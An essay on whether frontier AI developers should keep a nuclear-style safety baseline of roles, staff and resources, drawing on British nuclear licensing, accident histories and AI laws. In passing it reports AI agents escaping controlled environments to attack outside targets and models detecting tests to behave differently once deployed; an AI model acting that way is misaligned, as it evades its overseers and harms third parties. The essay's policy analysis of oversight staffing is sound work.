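# Defining a minimum baseline of safety roles and resources at a frontier AI developer

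## What a nuclear baseline is

A nuclear baseline is an operator's documented demonstration that its structure, staffing and competence are sufficient for nuclear safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's civil nuclear sites, expects every company with a site licence to keep one and to check reorganisations against it. The practice reflects past accidents, several outside the nuclear industry, in which the organisation failed as well as the equipment. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), the industry's good practice guide, cites Esso's Longford plant, where people died in a fire and explosion after the company had moved key expertise elsewhere without properly considering the consequences. It also cites the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, after which investigators concluded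 that the safety organisation had lacked the capability and resources to be an effective voice in technical discussions.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also depend on particular people to do particular safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities or monitoring how it behaves in use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) does not count companies that only build products on top of such models as frontier developers. California's frontier AI law similarly covers entities that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model using a large amount of computing power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

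A safety claim is a statement about a model or its safeguards that a decision to train, use or release the model depends on. An example is "This model cannot give a novice serious help with a biological weapon." A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It puts safety claims in order and explains why the evidence supports them. Buhl and colleagues stress that good test results alone are not a safety case, because the developer still has to argue that the results show the system is safe enough. The nuclear industry has long used safety cases, and ONR's *Safety cases*, which the regulator rewrote in June 2026, defines them almost identically.

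A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. It applies to all the company's frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts at least 12 companies with a framework by late 2025. California now requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish one, according to the bill summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The frameworks have grown fuller since, though the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that they sometimes lack clear decision authority. A developer can also promise a test in its framework without recording how many people it needs to run it, which is the kind of information a nuclear operator has to record.

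### Licence Condition 36 and the guide

Condition 36 of a British nuclear site licence covers organisational capability. *LC 36*, ONR's April 2026 guide for inspectors, reproduces its six paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires the licensee to "provide and maintain adequate financial and human resources" for the safe operation of the site. Paragraph 2 requires it to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. Under the remaining paragraphs, the licensee must classify changes by their safety significance and document why each one is safe. ONR may require the licensee to get its arrangements for managing change approved, and the licensee may not then alter them without further approval. ONR can also order the licensee to halt a reorganisation, which may resume only with ONR's consent. The condition applies to the whole company, so it covers decisions made at corporate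 headquarters as well as on the site.

The word "baseline" does not appear in those six paragraphs. It comes from guidance, chiefly ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), now at issue 5.2. This is a technical assessment guide. ONR's *Technical assessment guides* explains that inspectors apply such guides at their discretion and operators read them to learn what the regulator expects. The law requires adequate resources and controlled change, and a baseline is the accepted way to show both. In practice, operators have little choice but to produce one, since the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum treats a baseline as a requirement for anyone applying for a licence.

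ONR gives the baseline two purposes. The main one is to demonstrate that the operator has suitable and sufficient structures, staff and competence for every activity that could affect nuclear safety. The other is to state the intended staffing clearly, so that the operator can judge the effect of a proposed change against it. A list of current employees would partly serve the second purpose, since later lists could be compared with it, but not the first, because an understaffed organisation could also produce such a list. ONR therefore does not accept a statement of the status quo unless the operator has evidence that it is adequate.

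In the same guide, ONR describes the baseline as a formal expression of the "people safety case". The phrase applies an engineering practice to people. Operators would assess the risk before modifying a safety-related pump, and the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum argues that changes to people, responsibilities and skills deserve an equal level of thought. ONR also lists staffing levels and training requirements among the matters that a safety case should consider, so the engineering case itself depends partly on people.

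### How far down the list goes

The first two of the guide's ten principles set the scope of the baseline. It covers every activity that could affect nuclear safety, including drafting safety documents, governing the company, overseeing bought-in services, and work whose faults would come to light only later. The organisation it describes must be able to handle steady operation, periods of change and emergencies. It is therefore larger than the minimum complement, which is the people who must be on duty at a given moment. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum uses the term "fully capable organisation" and warns that an operator cannot sustain work at minimum staffing and should fall back on it only in adverse circumstances.

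A role's place on the list depends on its effect on nuclear safety, not its rank. ONR expects the operator to work down through the organisation until it reaches a level where it can see no effect on nuclear safety, rather than stopping at supervisors. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum also worries about including too many roles. Canteen staff arguably support safety by feeding the people who run the plant, but subjecting their jobs to full scrutiny would draw effort away from jobs that matter more. Finance, procurement and general administration normally stay off the list unless someone there has a specific nuclear safety duty.

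ONR names maintainers, safety case authors, control room staff and independent peer assessors as examples of people below management level whose work can affect nuclear safety. At an imagined site, one supervisor and six maintainers look after the standby cooling pumps, and a safety case author writes the argument for how long a pump may be out of service. If the baseline stopped at supervisors, it would show one person needed and one in post, even after the operator let two maintainers go. Yet a maintainer who reassembles a valve wrongly creates a fault that may stay hidden until the pump has to start, and a smaller team has less time for the checks that might catch it. An error by the safety case author can have wider effects, because every shift works within the limits the author derived.

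The operator lists posts and roles. A post is a position on the organisation chart. A role is a specific activity or responsibility, and one post may carry several. For example, one of the six maintainers might also belong to the site's emergency team. If the company abolishes that person's post, the site loses both roles, and the emergency role is easier to overlook. Where an operator combines roles, ONR wants it to show that they do not conflict (nobody should both run and oversee an activity) and that the person has the capacity to do them all.

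### Numbers, competence and control

Principles three and four cover how many people the operator needs and what they must be able to do. For each role, the operator states how many people it requires and why, then how many it has. The required number includes an allowance for leave, training and sickness, which the industry calls a utilisation factor. ONR also accepts a baseline that starts from the present staff, if the operator can explain how it knows they are enough. For a long-established organisation, a record of good operational and safety performance at that staffing level may be sufficient evidence.

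An operator whose staffing is below the required level is not automatically at fault, but it must know where the gap is, have measures to deal with the consequences, and have a credible plan to close it by recruiting, moving staff, bringing in contractors, or reducing or delaying the work. ONR also sees a danger when demand rises but staffing does not. Principle four adds a process for medium- and long-term staff planning, which matters where specialists take years to train.

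Competence is the combination of knowledge, qualifications and experience that a person needs to perform a specific role. The baseline should state or point to the competence each role requires, and point to evidence that the people in those roles have it, but it need not reproduce their training records. ONR tells its inspectors to confirm that individuals can realistically perform their roles to the required standard, which is a harder test than checking that every post is filled.

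Principle five concerns governance. The company that holds the licence is legally responsible for safety, so it has to show that it remains in control, with a clear line from the board to the front line. Two functions get particular attention. The design authority is the part of the organisation that understands how the plant is meant to work and the limits within which it stays safe. An intelligent customer is a buyer with enough expertise to specify outside work, supervise it and judge the result. Both are part of what ONR calls the core safety capability, meaning the knowledge, experience and resources that an operator should keep in-house so that it never loses control and oversight of safety.

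Under principles six and seven, whether a contractor belongs in the baseline depends on their function rather than on who pays their salary. The baseline includes contractors who work inside the organisation, under its procedures and in continuing roles. The operator marks these roles so that it can see how exposed it would be if the contract ended. Contractors brought in for a particular project are not included, but the employees who specify and supervise their work are. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum gives crane maintenance and hiring extra safety case authors during a peak as examples of such work. An operator may therefore outsource a good deal of work, as long as it keeps people who can tell whether it was done properly.

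### Justification and upkeep

Principle eight requires the operator to justify the baseline with evidence. ONR considers a detailed task analysis of every activity impracticable and puts more weight on performance indicators, such as work backlogs. It also expects a vulnerability analysis, a search for places where the organisation risks losing people or skills it needs. Typical findings are contractors in important roles, staff with too many duties, a cluster of approaching retirements, and singletons, which are roles that only one person can fill. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum reserves the term "singleton" for technical expertise rather than managerial competence.

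A worked example in the forum's guide shows why a headcount is not enough. The baseline requires one engineer and one safety case author, and the operator has one of each, so neither line shows a shortfall. But the engineer is a singleton with no immediate successor and no mitigation in place, and the entry is marked as needing action. The safety case author has a successor who is already working through a training plan. If both people resigned, the organisation could still do only the safety case author's job.

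Principles nine and ten cover how the baseline is produced and maintained. The baseline need not be a single document. It can be a database, or an overview that draws on the operator's systems for personnel, training and project planning, provided those systems flag baseline roles so that any proposal to change one triggers a review under Licence Condition 36. ONR expects a review of the baseline at least once a year, even if little has changed. Replacing one competent person with another need not trigger the change procedure, but replacing an employee with a contractor does. A single fixed baseline may not suit a site that is under construction or approaching closure, so the operator can prepare one for each phase and pause before the next phase to confirm that the right people are in place.

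No AI regulator appears to require a document like this. The equivalent at a frontier AI developer would be a safety baseline that sets out the roles, people, computing capacity and decision authority the company needs to keep its safety claims true. What would the baseline have to list, and how would a regulator or auditor decide that a particular cut had taken the company below it?

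## Whether the idea carries over to AI developers

David Robinson, a former member of OpenAI's safety team, wants AI labs to copy the redundant safeguards and careful planning of aviation and nuclear power, so that an occasional human error does not end in disaster, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its frontier model launches. His essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" (*The Atlantic*, 3 October 2026) criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge.

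OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. The company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

Robinson knew OpenAI's safety process from the inside, but the essay is one former employee's judgement, and it asks for something much broader than a staffing document. A baseline deals with redundancy among people. If only one person can interpret a dangerous-capability test, the company has no second layer when that person is ill. The case for giving AI developers such a document can be put as an argument with four premises:

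1. Loss of organisational capacity contributes to accidents.
2. A frontier AI developer's safety claims depend on people doing continuing work.
3. The developer can list that work and estimate how many people it takes.
4. An outsider can tell when people have stopped doing it.

If all four premises hold, a safety baseline would be useful. Past accidents are directly relevant to the first. The other three concern AI developers, and experience from the nuclear industry cannot establish them.

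### Accidents after reorganisations

Tait and Whitehead (2017), in *Organisational Change Management*, reviewed accidents in several industries that followed badly managed reorganisations. One took place on 30 September 1999 at JCO's uranium processing plant in Tokaimura, Japan. Workers poured several times the permitted amount of enriched uranium solution into a precipitation tank, bypassing two pieces of equipment meant to prevent a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction (criticality). Three workers developed acute radiation syndrome, and some members of the public received radiation doses.

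JCO had restructured a year earlier, under commercial pressure from the deregulation of Japan's electricity market. The crew in the conversion building, where the accident happened, got more work and began working night shifts. The crew then lost its most experienced member to a health problem that Tait and Whitehead attribute to the new conditions. Several of the remaining workers were inexperienced, and they wanted to finish quickly because management was pressing them. According to an analysis that Tait and Whitehead cite, this played an important role in the decision to bypass procedures.

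That chain of events is fairly specific and took only a year, but the reported root causes are inadequate regulatory oversight, a poor safety culture, and inadequate training and qualification. The restructuring is reported as contributing to those causes, and nobody can know whether the old crew would have refused the shortcut.

The Nimrod case is a looser comparison. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, when leaking fuel met an ignition source. All 14 people on board died. In an independent review, Charles Haddon-Cave examined the organisation as well as the leak. The government's 1998 Strategic Defence Review had called for a 20% budget reduction. In the years of upheaval that followed, the RAF moved from departments based on specialist functions to mixed project teams, enlarged its management structures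 and outsourced more work. In Tait and Whitehead's summary, these changes diluted responsibility. The contributing factors included engineers moving into non-specialist leadership roles and a shift from a safety culture to a business culture focused on cutting costs.

The crash came eight years after the defence review, and Tait and Whitehead do not link the fire to the loss of any particular post. Poor management of change was one of several managerial and organisational causes. The finding is only that the reorganisation weakened the organisation's control over safety, not that the cuts caused the fire.

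Both cases also come from a collection of accidents chosen because a reorganisation had gone wrong. The collection leaves out every company that cut staff and had no accident, so it cannot show how often reorganisations end badly. It supports the modest claim that lost capacity contributes to accidents, which is all the argument needs, but it cannot show that losing a fifth of the safety staff raises the risk by a specific amount.

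A baseline should at least have flagged the heavier workload and the loss of the most experienced worker at Tokaimura, and it might have flagged the engineers' moves in the Nimrod case. It would have helped much less against a change in culture, which is what Robinson blames at OpenAI. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises the complaint as being about culture and not about a missing rule. This counts against a baseline, which is a rule of sorts. But part of Robinson's complaint is that OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, and that depends partly on how much work the company gives to how many people. A baseline can show managers that imbalance, though they may still ignore it.

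### Safety claims that need upkeep

Every measure in OpenAI's reply to Robinson requires ongoing work by staff. For example, if a developer says it would notice customers using its model to plan cyberattacks, that claim depends on people who maintain the detection software, read the alerts and decide which accounts to block. If most of them leave, the developer is less likely to notice such attacks, even if the model has not changed.

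Some safety claims do not depend on a company keeping its safety staff. For example, a company might test a small model, find that it knows almost nothing about pathogens, and conclude that it cannot give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. If the testers all resigned, the model would not become any more capable.

Even that claim can go out of date, because users may connect the model to new tools or find better ways to draw out its capabilities. A test result may also have been misleading from the start. Robinson warns, according to Japan Today, that models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently once deployed. Somebody has to notice such problems and repeat the tests. Some claims therefore need more upkeep than others. A developer whose models are plainly too weak to do serious harm would need only a short baseline, but frontier developers are the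 least able to rely on their models being weak.

Automation is a different difficulty, because a developer may need few people if software, including other AI models, can run the tests and watch the logs. This is a good reason to expect the required numbers to fall. But like the nuclear industry's intelligent customer, the developer would still need staff who could test the automated monitor and recognise when it had missed something. It would also need people who could act on what the monitor found.

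### Sizing work that nobody has fully defined

Specifying the staff needed for AI safety seems falsely precise when the field has no settled list of tasks. A nuclear operator, by contrast, knows that its pumps need maintenance and roughly how long the job takes. Robinson argues that the AI industry has failed even to define alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values, let alone master it.

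The objection is strong for alignment research, where a baseline could probably set only a rough minimum. It is weaker elsewhere, because much of a developer's safety work is not open-ended research. A company that has promised to run certain tests before each release can list them, time them and name the people able to interpret them. It can do the same for reviewing alerts, controlling access to the model's files and answering emergency calls at night. Even an incomplete list would reveal if nobody had taken over the night calls after a reorganisation.

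The lack of data on outcomes is harder to overcome. No one has shown that a developer with 40 evaluators is safer than one with 20, or by how much. Nuclear operators don't have a formula either, but those that are long established can sometimes rely on their safety records. A frontier AI developer can hardly do that, because its record is short, its newest model may differ greatly from those that produced the record, and the record may not be good. Robinson cites incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their controlled environments and attacked outside targets.

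The developer would have to size its teams by workload instead. ONR suggests three broad measures of how an organisation is coping: work backlogs, excessive hours and the quality of work. It prefers leading indicators, which give warning before something fails, and accepts lagging ones only as an addition. At an AI developer, leading indicators might include the number of planned tests still unfinished when managers decide on a release, the age of the oldest unread alert, or the hours evaluators work in the fortnight before a launch.

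These measures can be misleading. For example, a team may have no backlog because it has quietly dropped half its tests. ONR therefore wants indicators of whether there are enough people, whether they have the right skills, and whether the organisation is achieving safety. An AI developer could adapt the first two fairly easily, but the third would require an agreed measure of how safe its models are, and there isn't one. A required level in a safety baseline would therefore be a reasoned estimate of the people needed to do specified work properly, not proof that the work is enough to make the model safe.

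### What outsiders can see

Much of what the public knows about safety staffing at OpenAI comes from people who have left. Fortune (2024) reported former employee Daniel Kokotajlo's account of resignations among researchers working on the safety of future, more general AI systems. The article named eight who had left, including co-founder John Schulman. Gizmodo later compiled a timeline of departures and dissolved teams. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after the team's leader, Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and disbanded its apparent successor, the Mission Alignment team, in February 2026.

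An outsider can learn from news of departures that posts are gone, but not what happened to the roles. The remaining researchers may have carried the same duties into other teams, in which case little was lost. Or the team may have kept its name for months after its members moved to product work.

People can hold posts without being able to do the work, so an organisation chart would not be enough to show that a developer meets the baseline. On the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha, where 167 people died in 1988, the operator used temporary promotions to cover for absent staff. Tait and Whitehead report that the manager in charge that night was not competent to handle the emergency and failed to coordinate a proper evacuation. After the Hatfield train crash in England in 2000, investigators found comprehensive maintenance procedures, but the people in maintenance roles did not meet the written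 requirements for those roles.

So the fourth premise is currently false for the general public. It could be true for an inspector who can interview staff, compare test plans with completed tests and look at the monitoring team's backlog. A safety baseline would make that inspection easier by stating which roles to look for, but it would help outsiders only if somebody had that access.

ONR can also act on what it finds, whereas most AI developers hold no licence that a regulator could withdraw. Other industries suggest that this difference is a matter of degree. Tait and Whitehead describe several in Britain whose rules on organisational change, as of 2017, were less strict than the nuclear industry's. Offshore oil and gas operators had to describe their organisation in a safety case and revise that document after a significant change, but no regulation governed how they managed the change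 itself. Operators of major chemical sites had similar duties. Mainline railway companies had to assess the risk of any significant organisational change, using a common European method. A baseline therefore need not come with the full licensing regime to be of some use.

The baseline could even be voluntary. A few days before Robinson's essay appeared, leading AI executives said after a White House meeting that they had committed to internal controls and outside analysts rather than government rules, according to Japan Today. Outside analysts could check a baseline, and the company's own managers could use one before a reorganisation to see which safety duties it would abolish. The weakness of a voluntary baseline is that a company planning to cut its evaluation team from ten people to six can first rewrite the document to require only six. To guard against this, someone outside the company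 would have to approve the revision, or at least see both versions and the reasons for the change.

### Fast releases and phased baselines

Robinson oversaw safety reports for 12 launches in at most three and a half years, or at least one every three and a half months on average. At that rate, if a developer reviewed its baseline only once a year, the minimum that ONR expects, three or more launches would happen between reviews. Teams also form and dissolve quickly, as the Gizmodo timeline shows, so a baseline that describes the company as it was a year ago would be of little use.

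Listing roles as well as posts solves part of this problem. For example, the role of deciding at night whether to cut off a model's network access can stay on the list even if the person who does it changes teams. A company can then reorganise as often as it likes, provided it knows which team has taken over each role before the old team closes.

Nuclear operators handle planned change with a phased baseline. They link staffing to the work programme, either through one assessment covering all the stages or through a series of baselines, so that the work always has a valid baseline. Before each new stage, they pause to check staffing, which ONR calls a hold point.

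Something similar could work for AI. Suppose a developer has four evaluators and two people monitoring a chatbot that only answers questions. Its next model is an agent that can use the internet on its own for days at a time. Even though nobody has left, two people cannot watch the agent around the clock. The company would find this gap at a hold point before the agent's first internal test. It could then recruit, borrow trained staff from another team, test the agent without internet access, or wait.

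An incident at the Paks nuclear plant in Hungary shows the kind of failure such a check might catch. The plant had contracted out the operation of its fuel cleaning system in 2000, and it kept that arrangement in 2003 for a much larger job. According to Tait and Whitehead, the plant's reactor operations staff had not developed, reviewed or approved the cleaning procedures. Thirty fuel assemblies overheated in the cleaning tank and were badly damaged when cold water rushed in.

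The escapes that Robinson describes began inside AI companies' own controlled environments, so a hold point just before public release would have come too late. A developer would need one before it starts to train a much more capable model and another before it lets that model act on internal systems. Stopping is at least commercially possible. Constantin reported that, in the week of Robinson's essay, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model in its Astra series after the model failed the company's safety tests. That decision was based on the model's results, whereas a staffing hold point would require checking beforehand whether the company had enough competent people to run and interpret the tests.

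The nuclear model fits AI less well on timing. An operator building a reactor knows years ahead that it will need trained control room staff, and it can start recruiting. An AI developer may discover what its model can do only after training it, when the next stage is weeks away and the specialists it needs are hard to find. At the hold point, the developer can then do little except delay or run a more limited test. Delay is sometimes right, but it puts the developer at the greatest disadvantage when competitors are about to release, and managers would be tempted to define the stages so broadly that they seldom reached a new one.

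Hold points also don't address losses partway through a stage, so the developer would still need ordinary change control. ONR wants operators to watch for the cumulative effect of small changes, and for changes to posts outside the baseline that push extra duties onto people inside it. It also expects a formal risk assessment when someone will be absent for more than four weeks. If a company launches a frontier model every three and a half months, four weeks is more than a quarter of the time between launches, so a developer copying the rule would probably have to shorten that period.

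## Fixed numbers, adequacy standards and declared baselines

"Minimum staffing" can mean the people who must be on duty at any given time, even overnight, or the much larger group a company needs to cover those shifts and do the rest of its safety work. A developer can have enough people on duty without having the larger group, so a staffing rule has to specify which one it requires.

### Four different numbers

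Suppose a developer claims it would notice within minutes if its AI agent began attacking outside computers, and keeps two people on watch at all hours to make that true. The minimum complement is two, and filling both seats for the 168 hours in a week takes 336 hours of work. If everyone works 40 hours a week and the company assumes a utilisation factor of 0.8, each person supplies 32 hours, so the watch needs 10.5 people, rounded up to 11. The company also needs three people to maintain the detection software and investigate anything the watch missed, which brings the required level to 14.

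Two of the three software jobs are vacant, so the actual level is 12. A visitor at night would find both seats filled and might think the team was fully staffed. Managers would like 20 people by next year, so that some can research better ways of monitoring agents. Twenty is an aspirational target, and missing it would not make any current safety claim false. Being two people below the required level might make one false, because detection software that nobody maintains gradually stops catching new kinds of attack.

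ONR recognises that actual staffing may exceed the required level. With 16 people in post, the developer could lose two without a shortfall, so a baseline does not prohibit every cut. The required level also depends on people's other duties, because ONR expects an operator to count staff who have them as less available for nuclear safety. If the people on watch gave a quarter of their available hours to product work, each would supply 24 hours a week, and the watch would need 14 people instead of 11.

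### Staff who only keep things running

A nuclear baseline must exceed the minimum complement and include more than the staff who could keep a shut-down plant safe. ONR wants it to cover everything the licence allows the company to do, including setting safety policy and the support and review work that keeps the plant consistent with its design. A site could go months without an incident after losing all its reviewers, but it would have nobody to assess the next modification. ONR makes an exception only for an operator whose purpose is to keep the site out of operation.

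At a frontier AI developer, the equivalent shortcut would be to count only the staff who could keep an already released model running, such as the engineers who look after the servers, the people on watch and someone to answer urgent reports. The service could run smoothly for a long time with just them, but nobody would test the next model or check whether new tools had made the old one more dangerous.

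The comparison with a shut-down reactor is imperfect, because a shut-down reactor has stopped its chain reaction, while a released model is still in full use. A company that has withdrawn its models and only guards the stored files would be a closer counterpart. It could reasonably declare a baseline made up mostly of security staff, whereas a company still serving millions of users could not.

### A number in the rule

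US federal regulations set how many licensed operators and senior operators must be on shift at a nuclear reactor site at all times. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), in July 1983, after the Three Mile Island accident. A site with one operating reactor needs two senior operators and two operators, and a site whose only reactor is shut down needs one of each.

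In staffing criteria issued in 1980, before the rule, the NRC wanted one senior operator in the control room at all times except during cold shutdown. It also wanted the shift supervisor to be free to move around the site, which is why a second senior operator was needed.

This is a minimum complement, not a required level. On the assumptions used above, keeping four seats filled around the clock takes 21 people, and each plant has to work that out for itself. The rule also counts only licensed operators, although an emergency requires other staff too. The NRC's *Issue 175* describes later events that raised doubts about whether a night or evening crew, including its unlicensed staff, could do everything an emergency demanded. In 1986 the NRC had encouraged plants to merge one senior operator's post with that of the shift technical advisor, the engineer who advises the crew. The merger leaves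 the number of senior operators unchanged but gives one of them two jobs in an emergency.

Even so, the rule is hard to evade, because a plant cannot turn an office worker into a licensed operator by changing a job title. A law requiring ten safety evaluators at every AI developer would lack that protection, since nobody licenses evaluators. It would also set the same number for a company testing a simple chatbot and one testing an agent that can work alone for days.

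### The one-third proposal

The best-known figure for AI safety spending comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Although phrased as a minimum, the figure reflects a view about how society should balance this work against other AI research. It is not based on the work that a particular developer has promised to do.

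If safety's share of AI research spending were used as a floor, it would miss some cuts to safety work and register a drop when nothing had been cut. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on AI research, including $1 billion on safety. If it halves both figures, safety's share is still a third, but the company may have lost half its evaluators. If it instead doubles the total to $6 billion and leaves safety spending alone, the share falls to a sixth even though no one has left. That could still be a problem, because more research on capabilities usually creates more models to test, but a manager would have to look at the workload to find out.

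A research budget may also leave out people whom a safety baseline would have to include, such as those who watch for attacks at night. The company decides which projects to call safety research, so it can raise the share by relabelling some of them. The proposal can still be useful as a target, because companies that met it would fund open-ended research that no current safety claim depends on, which a baseline would mostly leave out. Pledges to give safety teams a fixed share of computing capacity raise similar problems.

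### Adequate and appropriate resources

Licence Condition 36 requires "adequate" financial and human resources but sets no numbers. Britain applies the same approach beyond nuclear sites. ONR cites regulations from 1999 under which every employer must appoint competent people to help it with health and safety. The employer must ensure that their number, time and resources are adequate for the size of the task and the risk.

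The nearest equivalent in AI is the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which sets out how providers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories of its safety chapter commit to defining who is responsible for managing severe risks at each level of the company, and to giving those people appropriate resources. Measure 8.2 lists human, financial, informational and computational resources. Licence Condition 36 covers only human and financial resources, but the Code's longer list suits AI better. An evaluator needs computing capacity to run tests, and may need to know how the model was trained to choose the right ones.

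The Code sets a similar standard for serious incidents: resources must be appropriate to the severity of the incident and the model's role in it. This standard is hard to plan for, because a company learns how severe an incident is only after it has begun, when it is too late to hire anyone. The Code is more specific about testing. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the Code recommends that evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model before release, along with adequate staff, engineering support and computing capacity.

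Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign still have the underlying duties. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other adequate means that it complies with the AI Act. Kodama and Chen give August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Act lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

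A regulator could use these powers to ask how a company knows its safety teams are large enough. But the Code does not require the company to write down a required staffing level and compare its actual staffing with it. ONR's inspectors ask whether an operator with a shortfall can justify continuing the work. An AI Office official who wanted to ask the same question would first have to establish what staffing the company was supposed to have.

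### A number the company declares

The United States also has a newer reactor licensing route, Part 53, under which the applicant proposes the number, positions and qualifications of its operators. The NRC reviews the proposal instead of prescribing a figure for each reactor. The aim is to fit staffing to the plant's design and the operators' workload.

The applicant must support its proposal with evidence. Under the eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, the section of the federal regulations that sets the requirements, the applicant first shows which of the plant's safety functions depend on human action, which on automation, and which on design features that work by themselves. If the plant depends on operators to deal with accidents, the applicant must then show, with analysis of how people work, that the proposed crew is sufficient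 in every mode of operation. The staffing plan also covers maintenance, engineering, security and emergency response, and is much broader than the 1983 rule.

A plant that can deal with accidents without its operators has an easier task, but it still needs enough licensed people to monitor its reactors continuously and ensure that somebody is always responsible for them. Similarly, a frontier developer that relied on AI models to monitor other AI models might declare a much smaller team than one that relied on human reviewers. It would still have to explain which decisions it had delegated to software and who remained responsible.

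The company proposes staffing numbers in a plan, which the NRC approves along with the plant's licence. The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* then obliges the company to maintain the approved staffing until it has permanently shut down the plant and removed the fuel.

The British baseline is also a declared number, but it rests on a general duty of adequacy rather than advance approval of a staffing plan. ONR cites a similar expectation among Western European nuclear regulators that operators systematically analyse how many staff they need and document the analysis. In both the British and the newer American approach, the company calculates the number first because it knows its own work best, and an expert regulator can challenge the result.

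### What California and New York require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has some features of a declared baseline but does not require developers to declare one. It requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates) to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, securing model files and responding to incidents. The ninth is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes."

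That is the whole internal governance item. Neither it nor any other duty the law places on developers mentions staff numbers, competence, budgets or computing capacity for safety work. The law does refer to the "necessary human expertise" to run a computing platform, but that is a public platform the state may build. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a copy of the codified framework section, lists no amendment since enactment.

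The law's whistleblower rules come slightly closer to a list of safety roles. They protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer must notify these employees of their rights, and to do so reliably it has to know who they are. A list of them could be a useful starting point for recording the actual staffing level in a safety baseline, but it would not show how many such people the company needs.

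New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is almost identical on governance. It uses the same phrase about internal governance practices but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them. It does not mention safety staffing or resources either. The only headcount it specifies is three contacts for official inquiries.

New York may be able to go further without a new law. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make and enforce rules. The act itself allows the new office to consider additional reporting that would promote safety and transparency. A rule that developers report required and actual staffing might qualify, though a developer could argue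 that it exceeds the act's purpose.

In both states, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and New York allows up to $3 million for later violations. A staffing promise in a framework could therefore be binding. If a California developer promised to keep 14 people on its monitoring team and then cut the team to nine, the Attorney General could sue. But a company that promised only "appropriate oversight" would be much harder to sue, so the penalty gives developers' lawyers a reason to keep numbers out of frameworks.

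The developer can also change its promise. Both laws give it 30 days after materially modifying its framework to publish the new version and a justification. Outsiders could then see that the number had fallen from 14 to nine, unless the company redacted it on permitted grounds such as security. But they would see it only after the change, and neither law gives the state the power to reject the lower number. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the California approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and giving government the means to verify their claims. On staffing, the state has nothing specific to verify unless the company volunteers it. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, which would be one opportunity to ask for more detail on staffing.

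Illinois is the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year to review their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor could check whether a developer has as many people in post as it declared, but only if it had declared a staffing level.

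### Which form suits a frontier developer

A fixed number is the most predictable option, since managers can count their staff before a reorganisation and know whether they comply. But in AI it would probably be wrong within a year or two. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for mandatory transparency partly because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The American operator rule of 1983 came about three years after the 1980 criteria. At the rate of launches that Robinson oversaw at OpenAI, a developer would release about ten frontier models in that time.

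An adequacy standard lasts longer than a fixed number, but a company may not learn what the standard requires until a regulator disagrees with the company's interpretation. British nuclear operators have detailed guidance and inspectors they can ask. AI developers have little beyond the Code's list of resources, so for now it is hard for them to predict what a regulator will consider "appropriate". A declared number is uncertain only until the regulator accepts it, and then both sides can work from the same figure.

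A company that declares its own baseline will be tempted to declare too little. The temptation is smaller if the company has to derive the number from its safety claims. Suppose a developer says that someone is always watching its agent, and then declares a watch team of four. If each works 32 hours a week, they supply 128 hours, which is not enough to keep even one person on watch for all 168 hours of the week. An auditor could reject that declaration by arithmetic alone. The company would then have to hire more people or withdraw the claim, and withdrawing it might prevent the company from releasing the agent. Research teams are harder to check this way, because no similar calculation gives the number of alignment researchers a company needs.

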